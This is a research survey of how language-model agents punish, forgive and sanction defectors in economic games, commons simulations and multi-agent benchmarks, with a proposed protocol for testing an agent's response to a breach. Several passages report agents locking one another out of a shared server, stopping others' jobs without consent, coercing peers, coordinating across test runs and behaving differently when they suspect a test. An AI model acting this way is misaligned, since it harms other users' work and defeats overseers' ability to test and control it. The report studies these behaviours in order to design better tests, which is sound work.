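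Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran nearly the same game on twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The option to punish lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared, in one case by about half of the endowment. Agents punished others in a median of 97% of runs, spending a median of 2.5 points per agent per round. That destroys 10 points per agent, counting both the punishers' spending and the targets' losses, when full cooperation would bring each agent only 12.

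Contributions fell furthest among the models that spent most on punishment. Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Without punishment, ten of eleven models had kept their contributions steady or raised them, so agents that were doing nothing wrong probably received much of the punishment.

All twelve models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The results are a good reason not to trust small models with the power to punish, but they are weak evidence of what a much larger model would do.

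### Does the name of a sanction matter?

Teo called the sanction a "deduction" in his main comparison. He also tried three other names for the same sanction. The table again shows last-round contributions.

| Model size | No sanctions | "Deduction" | "Fee" | "Points" | "Punishment" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | 9.78 | 9.34 | 11.08 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | 16.03 | 13.07 | 12.57 |
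| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | 7.73 | 5.92 | 10.70 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 7.98 |

Harsher names for the sanctions didn't lead to lower contributions, so Teo attributes the decline to what the sanctions cost the agents. He is probably right that emotional tone isn't the cause, but the sanction's name still made a large difference. The 14B model's contributions fell by 1.8 tokens with "punishment" and by 6.6 with "points", while the 7B model's rose slightly with "fee". "Points" may have produced bad results because the word usually means something good, and a small model may give points to the members it approves of.

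When Bin Tareaf reversed the order of the two actions in the prompt, Qwen3-14B cooperated 58 percentage points less often and Llama 3.1 40 points less. Changes like this, which alter the prompt's form but not its content, had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes to content did in 56 of 111. Telling Qwen3-8B to reason step by step lowered its cooperation by 99 points, which makes it harder to generalise from the stability of Claude Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

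A researcher's software can also distort a result. Teo's program treats a reply it can't read as a decision not to punish. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes a program that, when it can't read a move, retries once and then records a defection. A model that formats its answers badly would look lenient in the first study and hostile in the second.

### Where punishment seemed to work

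Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, had eight agents running on Llama 3 70B eat out in two groups of four that split the bill. An agent defected by ordering the expensive meal. The researchers assigned each agent one of four strategies, taken from Boyd and Richerson's model:

- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish defectors.
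- Moralists do the same, and also punish anyone who fails to punish.
- Easy-going cooperators order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Reluctant cooperators defect until someone punishes them, then cooperate.

After each meal, an agent could switch to the strategy of a randomly chosen agent, and was more likely to do so if that agent had done better. Reluctant cooperators took over in the two simulations where the prompt didn't specify how many points the punisher and the target would lose. In the four where the target lost 3 or 6 points and the punisher lost 1, the two punishing strategies took over instead.

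The agents always followed their assigned strategies correctly, and a formula determined which agents switched strategies. The six simulations therefore show that a language model can carry out an assigned punishment rule, and that the rule then has roughly the effect Boyd and Richerson predicted. They show little about whom Llama would punish without an assigned strategy.

In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), Gupta, Zhong and colleagues gave ten agents a shared lake to fish. They hid the formula that linked fishing effort to later catches, because a model may have memorised how to cooperate in games with visible payoffs. Agents could fine each other, and the group voted every round on a policy written in plain language. The researchers prompted agents to consider punishing those who violated that policy or their own beliefs.

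DeepSeek-R1 did best when fish regrew quickly, and often kept the fish population going for all 50 rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, groups lasted 16 rounds on average without voting or information about peers' success, and 27 with voting alone. The researchers switched off punishment only in simulations of simple rule-following agents, where cooperation then collapsed. Their results therefore suggest that agreeing on a rule helps, but don't show that punishment helped the language models.

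In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) studied punishment across generations of agents that could donate to one another. The more successful agents passed their strategies on to the next generation. When the researchers added costly punishment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to reach higher scores, while GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not.

### Why the studies disagree

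| Study | Models | Who decided whom to punish | Did the agents have a rule to enforce? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Nine versions, early 2025 | The model | No | Mostly rewards, contributions from 5 to 19 |
| Teo | Qwen 2.5 | The model | No | Slightly lower contributions |
| Bin Tareaf | Twelve small open-weight models | The model | No | Lower contributions in four of nine |
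| Warnakulasuriya and colleagues | Llama 3 70B | The assigned strategy | Yes | Punishers replaced defectors if the prompt stated the costs |
| Gupta and colleagues | Seven models | The model, guided by the group's policy | Yes | Longer survival with voting, effect of punishment unknown |

The results probably disagree mostly because the diners were assigned strategies, so they knew what counted as defecting and what to do about it. Teo's agents knew only what each member had contributed and that they could take tokens away. Nobody had told them that members ought to contribute, so they had no settled norm to enforce.

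People often bring a norm of fairness to such a game. Herrmann's experiments in 16 cities suggest that punishment works badly where that norm is weak, and it may work badly among small models for the same reason. The test-suite agents have a written rule of 20 minutes each, which should make it easier for them to punish the right agent. Repeating Teo's experiment with a one-sentence rule like this added to the prompt would test the idea directly.

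The imitation formula also made a difference, because it automatically spread the strategies that earned more in the diner's dilemma. Teo's agents instead had to draw their own conclusions from being punished, and they barely adjusted their behaviour from round to round.

When agents write the rules themselves, they seem to prefer to leave punishment to someone else. *Internal vs. External* reports deliberations in which agents proposed penalties, but only ones that an overseer or the simulation itself would impose.

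### How readily do models forgive?

*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata et al., 2025) reports early tests in which GPT-4 kept defecting in the repeated prisoner's dilemma after its partner had defected only once. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) describes tournaments between models and classic strategies. Gemini models exploited cooperators and retaliated against defectors, OpenAI's models cooperated even when this hurt their results, and Claude was the quickest to restore cooperation.

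Affonso's newer data include how often each model cooperated after its opponent had just cooperated or defected.

| Model | After cooperation | After a defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
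| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Claude again forgave more often than Gemini, but both rates are far below the one defection in three that generous tit for tat can safely forgive with the usual payoffs. If two agents always cooperated after cooperation and forgave 4.5% of defections, a single mistaken defection would set off about 21 retaliatory defections on average. It would set off two if they forgave a third of defections, and more than 300 at Gemini 3 Flash's rate of 0.3%.

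These rates may make the models look harsher than they are. Some opponents defected in every round, and an agent is right not to forgive such an opponent. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders and compares them to the unforgiving strategy Grim, but tit for tat would also cooperate 0% of the time after a defection. The two strategies differ in how they treat an opponent that defects once and then returns to cooperation, and an average over all opponents can't show that difference. The newest models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

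Llama 3.3 cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, so a partner could gain by defecting against it. The same model contributed more than any other in Guzman Piedrahita's game, so a developer who had seen only one of these results would have misjudged it.

A new version can also behave very differently from its predecessor. Cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, although it was 48.4% for the larger GPT-5.4. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. This may be why Payne and Alloui-Cros found OpenAI's models so cooperative, while Affonso found some of them so selfish. A group that tunes its response rules to one version should recheck them after every upgrade.

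Some models stop cooperating once nobody can retaliate. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, players knew the game would last ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. An agent like Gemini 3 Pro might follow the test-suite norm for months, then break it in the final hour.

What a model says after a defection does not reliably predict what it will do next. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) studied how four commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, apologised in the prisoner's dilemma. The models differed considerably in when they apologised, and their next moves did not always match their cooperative words.

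### How agents respond to being punished

A sanction can reform a defector only if the defector reacts to it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested this in *Guardrails Between Agents* with a simulated town of agents running on xAI's Grok. They chose Grok because it had been the most violent model in an earlier simulation. Agents could steal, punch and burn down buildings, and victims could report them. When victims could report from anywhere, signed records of every action proved 92% of reports, while witnesses alone proved 42%.

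Better proof seemed to reduce crime somewhat, with fewer crimes in four of five paired runs. But sanctions had no visible effect on the agents that received them. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time, and offenders later targeted the agents that had reported them. Blocking forbidden actions before they took effect brought crime to zero.

In the study where victims could report from anywhere, one agent received 54 of the 57 sanctions, and its prompt had pushed it towards crime. The sanctions couldn't change that prompt, just as they couldn't change the instructions of a test-suite agent whose principal had ordered it to contribute nothing. The result is therefore better evidence about agents with bad instructions than about whether Grok would respond to a fine. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' comparison of blocking and punishing is also not neutral,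 since two of them designed the blocking protocol, though they registered their plans in advance and published their data.

In another study, the agents belonged to three organisations, and the one that managed the town's records cheated. The victims kept filing reports, which had no effect. They never retaliated or proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed both.

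### From labelled games to real work

A model that recognises an experiment may repeat what it has read about that experiment. *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o recognised a repeated prisoner's dilemma without being told what the game was. When the researchers changed the payoffs, its reasoning still included part of the familiar version of the game. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, but three of ten models still defected in the last round, as players of the original game often do.

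Anagnou and Salge (2026) object in *In Search of Machine Normativity* that rewards and punishments work only on an agent that acts as if it has something to lose, which they call a stake. Much current research supplies the stake in the prompt, so it can't show which stakes models would act on without one being supplied. An agent that gives up tokens in a game may not give up its principal's time.

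There is some evidence that agents enforce norms outside labelled games. On MoltBook, agents began trading a token through posts in a fixed format. *MoltNet* (2026) examined 60 communities that discussed these posts but had not been invaded by them, and found complaints in 30. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm. But an agent gives up almost nothing by complaining, so neither finding shows that agents would make a sacrifice to enforce a norm. People may also have prompted some of the replies.

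Anthropic's experiment, which gave three agents incompatible orders on a shared server, can be compared more closely with Affonso's study because both used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. These were among the most cooperative models in Affonso's games, but about 60% of their runs on the shared server ended with one agent locking the others out.

The same two models also cooperated less than 5% of the time after a defection in the games, which suggests that they would retaliate in real work if they believed others were sabotaging them. Each agent on the server did believe this. The belief was wrong at first, and the games could not have revealed the agents' tendency to make that mistake, because every player in a game sees exactly what the other one did.

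## How can an agent's response to defection be tested?

A useful test has to include evidence as doubtful as what the agent will see in real work. Otherwise, it can't show how often the agent would punish an innocent agent. The test-suite group can serve as the setting, where B is the agent under test and a script controls A so that A behaves the same way in every trial.

### One trial, step by step

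1. The developer gives all four agents the rule of 20 minutes an hour and lets them follow it for ten hours. It then asks each agent in private what it expects the others to give and what it thinks they ought to give. If the answers don't match the rule, there is no settled norm to break, and the developer reports that group separately.
2. In hour 11, A's contribution is missing from the log and B's detector raises an alarm.
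3. B can read server records, question A, write to the principals and impose any sanction, including ones it should never use. If a 5-minute fine were the only sanction available, the test couldn't reveal that B would have locked A out for a month.
4. The group works for another 20 hours. The developer compares the outcome with a run that had no breach.

The developer then repeats the trial with different versions of the breach:

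| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Size | 5 or 20 minutes missing |
| Cause | A defected, made an error, followed its principal's orders, or was framed |
| Visibility | All members can see the breach, or only B can |
| Repetition | A's first breach, or its third |
| Explanation | None, a bare claim, or a claim with records (forged if A defected) |

A is innocent in three of the four cases, which serve as controls. In one, A spent its time on an outdated copy of the suite. In another, its principal ordered it to contribute nothing and will confirm this if asked. In the third, A did its share and another agent erased the entry. The alarm looks the same in all four cases, so an agent can tell them apart only by checking A's server records, asking A's principal or reading the log's edit history. An agent that punishes on the alarm alone will wrongly punish A in all three controls.

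### What to measure

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| False sanctions | Share of trials with an innocent A in which B sanctioned A |
| Missed defections | Share of real defections that B took for innocent or absorbed in silence |
| Proportionality | A's total loss from all penalties, divided by the 14 minutes needed to deter it |
| Time until cooperation resumes | Hours until all four agents have given 20 minutes for three hours in a row |
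| Losses to third parties | Minutes that C and D lose through B's response, on top of what A's breach took from them |
| Cases rightly passed to humans | Share of cases needing a human decision that B passed on, and share of other cases that it passed on needlessly |
| Gain available to an exploiter | The most that any scripted exploiter earns above what it would earn by complying |

Several of these measures are easy to satisfy individually. An agent that never acts imposes no false sanctions, and one that reports everything refers every case that needs a human. Average recovery time can also mislead. Groups that never recover have no recovery time, and if the developer leaves them out of the average, a rule that destroys half its groups may look fast. The developer should therefore also report how many groups recovered.

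The developer can estimate the exploiter's gain by writing scripts that defect every second hour, defect just before leaving, apologise without repaying, or return under a new name. The highest gain from any script is only a lower bound, since a cleverer exploiter might gain more. Training an agent solely to exploit B would be a harder test.

### Why average group payoff misleads

The average number of minutes that each agent has left at the end of an hour can't replace all these measures, because it can be nearly the same under rules that fail in different ways. Suppose one response rule punishes on every alarm, with the punisher giving up the usual 5 minutes to take 15 from the accused. This deters every agent, but B's detector still raises a false alarm in 5% of hours, and each false alarm takes 20 minutes from the group. The average is 31 minutes instead of 32. Under another rule, agents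 only send reports that nobody reads, and each agent defects in 10% of its hours. Each defection takes 12 minutes from the group, so the average is 30.8.

The punishing rule has the higher average even though all its penalties fall on innocent agents. An average also doesn't show who bears a loss. When A defects, the average falls by only 3 minutes, but B, C and D each lose 8.

### How many trials?

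Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new response rule lowers the rate of false sanctions from 5% of trials to 2%. If each trial starts with a false alarm, and false alarms occur in 5% of compliant hours, that would be a drop from one false sanction per 400 compliant hours to one per 1,000.

The usual standards are 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it does exist. They correspond to the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula for the number of trials per condition:

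*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.98) ÷ (0.05 − 0.02)² ≈ 585.

The developer therefore needs about 585 trials with the old rule and 585 with the new one, all with an innocent A. The developer can spread each set over the 72 innocent combinations in the table of versions, with about eight trials per combination. The full sets are enough to compare the two rules overall, but eight trials are too few to find out whether the new rule fails in a particular combination.

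The formula assumes independent trials. If the developer runs ten trials in each group, B's memory of the first may affect the rest. With *m* trials per group and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the required number grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. For ten trials and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1.9, and each rule needs about 1,112 trials. If all ten always came out the same way, they would provide only as much information as one trial, and each rule would need 5,850.

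Published studies of groups often use far fewer runs. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, ran each version of a simulated fishery five times. Five runs may reveal a large effect on whether the fish survive, but an agent that wrongly sanctions in 5% of runs would make no such errors in 77% of five-run tests.

### Melting Pot: unfamiliar partners

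No existing test bed covers this whole design, but several contain useful parts. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes more than 50 simple video games for reinforcement-learning agents and more than 250 test scenarios. Agents may practise in a game without limit, but in the test they meet bots they have never encountered. The tested agents are the majority in "resident" scenarios and the minority in "visitor" scenarios.

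Both modes would be useful for the test-suite group. Putting one copy of B among scripted agents would test whether B can follow a group's existing customs, and putting three copies of B with a scripted A would test whether they all punish the same breach.

Two of the games come close to testing a response to defection. One is the berry-planting game in which Vinitsky's agents learned norms from public sanctions. In one scenario, 14 tested agents share the field with two bots and should zap any bot that plants against the group's convention. In the other game, players row across a river in pairs. One scenario pairs the tested agent with five bots over eight races, and only one of the bots rows properly. The agent can change partners until it finds that bot and then refuse to row with the others, which is a simple form of exclusion.

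Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the tested agents, so a group could score well in the berry game by planting quickly and never sanctioning anyone. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring how the tested agents affect the bots' rewards, which would help reveal losses to third parties. But the games have no principals, no explanations and no humans an agent could report to.

### GovSim: a greedy newcomer

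*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a resource. In its fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but the fishery collapses if fewer than 5 tons are left. The five agents can therefore take 10 tons each every month. Two other scenarios use the same mathematics for a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs.

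Piatti and colleagues also gave four GPT-4o agents three months to learn to share the resource, then added a defector, a newcomer instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare.

| | Without newcomer | With newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average survival, in months | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average gain per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
| Equality (100 = all gain the same) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

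Survival fell from 8 of 15 runs to 5 of 15, with five runs in each of three scenarios, and a drop of that size could easily be chance. In one run that went well, the newcomer took a large catch at first, then took less after the others talked to it.

The newcomer was greedy, but it also didn't know the norm because it hadn't seen the earlier months. To separate the effects of greed and ignorance, a developer would also need to test a greedy newcomer that knows the norm and a well-meaning one that doesn't. Nearly half the groups collapsed even without a newcomer, so some groups may never have had a settled norm for the newcomer to break.

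GovSim's agents could respond only by talking or by changing their own catches. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) adds rules written by the agents, penalties for excessive catches, and the power to remove a member. These additions raised the share of groups that survived intact by 22.5 percentage points when fish were plentiful, but gave no advantage when there were too few fish to support everyone. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that GovSim also gives all agents the same role and rights. In a real repository, however, the defector may be the agent that controls everyone else's access.

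### The Concordia contest: sanctioning in conversation

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied Melting Pot's approach to text-based scenarios. Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all running on Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters. The agents haggled over fruit, organised strikes and negotiated alliances, while a language model acting as game master decided what happened. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1.

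Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. "Discouraging antisocial behavior" meant recognising uncooperative acts and sanctioning them appropriately. It was one of several skills whose presence in a scenario lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. But each score covers an agent's performance in the whole scenario, so it can't show whether the agent punished the wrong player, punished too harshly or did nothing.

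Many participants' agents scored much higher in the practice scenarios than in the final ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned their agents too closely to the practice set. A developer who adjusts B's response rule after each round of tests risks the same mistake and should keep some scenarios back for a final test.

### MAMUBench: agents with different principals

MAMUBench comes closest to the test-suite group because each agent works for a different person. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared teams of such agents with a single agent that served everyone, called a coordinator. They used 77 scenarios in four environments, and the benchmark includes 74 of these:

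- In the API-key environment, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight budget of AI tokens that is too small for all their jobs.
- In a merge queue, four agents try to get their code into a release before a deadline.
- In a clinic, patients' agents compete for appointments on a full calendar.
- In the personal-assistant environment, agents arrange a group meal or trip.

The table compares coordinators with teams that could exchange messages. The first two rows give the value of completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients seen in time where the patients they displaced also got new appointments.

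| | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the personal-assistant environment, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

The API-key results are a real example of how group payoff can mislead. Agents could stop one another's jobs, and OpenAI's and Qwen's models did so without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Runs where this happened usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario where it didn't. A developer who looked only at the score would therefore have favoured agents that stop other people's work without asking.

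As API-key teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. A response rule that works in a group of four may fail in a larger one because every agent waits for another to act.

A test of the test-suite group should also record what each agent had read when it acted, because an agent that seems to ignore a request may not have read it. In at least 94% of the personal-assistant runs where the team placed an order, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed it, but that agent had the message in view in only 47–67% of them. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed orders and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of Opus 5's reruns honoured the request, compared with 45.5% of reruns without the block.

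MAMUBench doesn't establish a norm, script a defection or measure how the victims of a takeover respond. It also uses a lot of tokens. One run of all 74 scenarios with Opus 5 teams processes about 3.4 billion, so 585 trials of average length would take about 27 billion.

Claude models judged whether a takeover had consent, and nobody checked their judgements against human ones. Even a fairly accurate judge can spoil a comparison of rare events. If it mislabels 3% of B's correct decisions as false sanctions, a true rate of 2% will look like about 5%. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) shows how to check a judge. Human experts agreed closely on how to classify failures in 150 records, and the researchers then compared a language model's labels with human ones. If the log records sanctions, researchers can count the sanctions themselves without a judge.

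### Will the agent behave the same way at work?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. *coercion and deception in ai to ai management* describes a benchmark in which one model must get another to do a task it refuses to do. When the prompt described the first model as the other's manager instead of its peer, every model from developers other than Anthropic became much more coercive, but the models also became more likely to suspect a test. The results may therefore understate how coercive these models would be as managers in real use.

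A developer can compare trials in which B's reasoning mentions a test with those in which it doesn't, though B may suspect a test without saying so. The developer can also vary the setting. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests for harmful behaviour by agents in seven industries, found that such behaviour was more common and differed more between models than studies of a single scenario suggest. For most models, combining a threat with an opportunity provoked it most reliably. Some trials should therefore put B's own work at risk and let B gain from A's removal.

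The mix of models also matters. GovSim's main tests and the Concordia contest used one model at a time, while *collaboration gap* (2026) predicts that deployed systems will combine independently developed agents with different information, tools and permissions. Groups of copies of one model are still worth testing because they are the most likely to repeat one another's mistakes. In mixed groups, B has to deal with agents that may read its messages differently or retaliate more readily.

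Finally, B needs real tools, because a model may not act on the views it expresses. In 新智元's *三个Claude互相封号、投毒、栽赃！* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's experiment with incompatible orders, Mythos Preview reasons that cutting off the other agents' access would be aggressive and could harm real colleagues, but does it anyway. A questionnaire would have missed this action. The tools must stay inside a sealed copy of the repository to protect outsiders and keep the trials independent. Independence is a concern because the copies of Mythos 5 that Anderson describes coordinated across separate test runs.

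### From simulation to deployment

In the quickest tests, a developer shows B a prepared log and records its first move. Each trial needs only a short exchange, so the developer can run thousands and discard rules that make B punish too readily. These tests can't measure recovery or retaliation, so the developer should then test the remaining rules on live groups in a sealed repository, with exploiters, a mix of models and the full range of sanctions.

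B can then join a real group in shadow mode, where it records how it would respond but people make the decisions. With 50 agents and the usual detector, B would face 585 false alarms in a little over six weeks, though a reviewer would have to check every alarm to find the false ones. Testers can also apply two response rules to the same alarms, which makes the comparison fairer.

If B does well, the principals can let it send queries, post notices and impose the agreed 5-minute fine. At first, a person should review every fine. The log for each case should record the alarm, what B had read, the evidence it checked, its response, everyone's losses and the version of its model. The principals can also agree to let the developer plant a few breaches and innocent cases among the real ones.

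A short period without mistakes is weak evidence that an agent rarely makes them. An agent that wrongly sanctions 2% of the innocent agents it investigates has a 13% chance of making no errors in 100 such cases. After 300 independent cases without an error, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, and can start reviewing only a sample of the fines. If false sanctions are more common than in shadow mode, B should go back to recording its decisions without acting on them.
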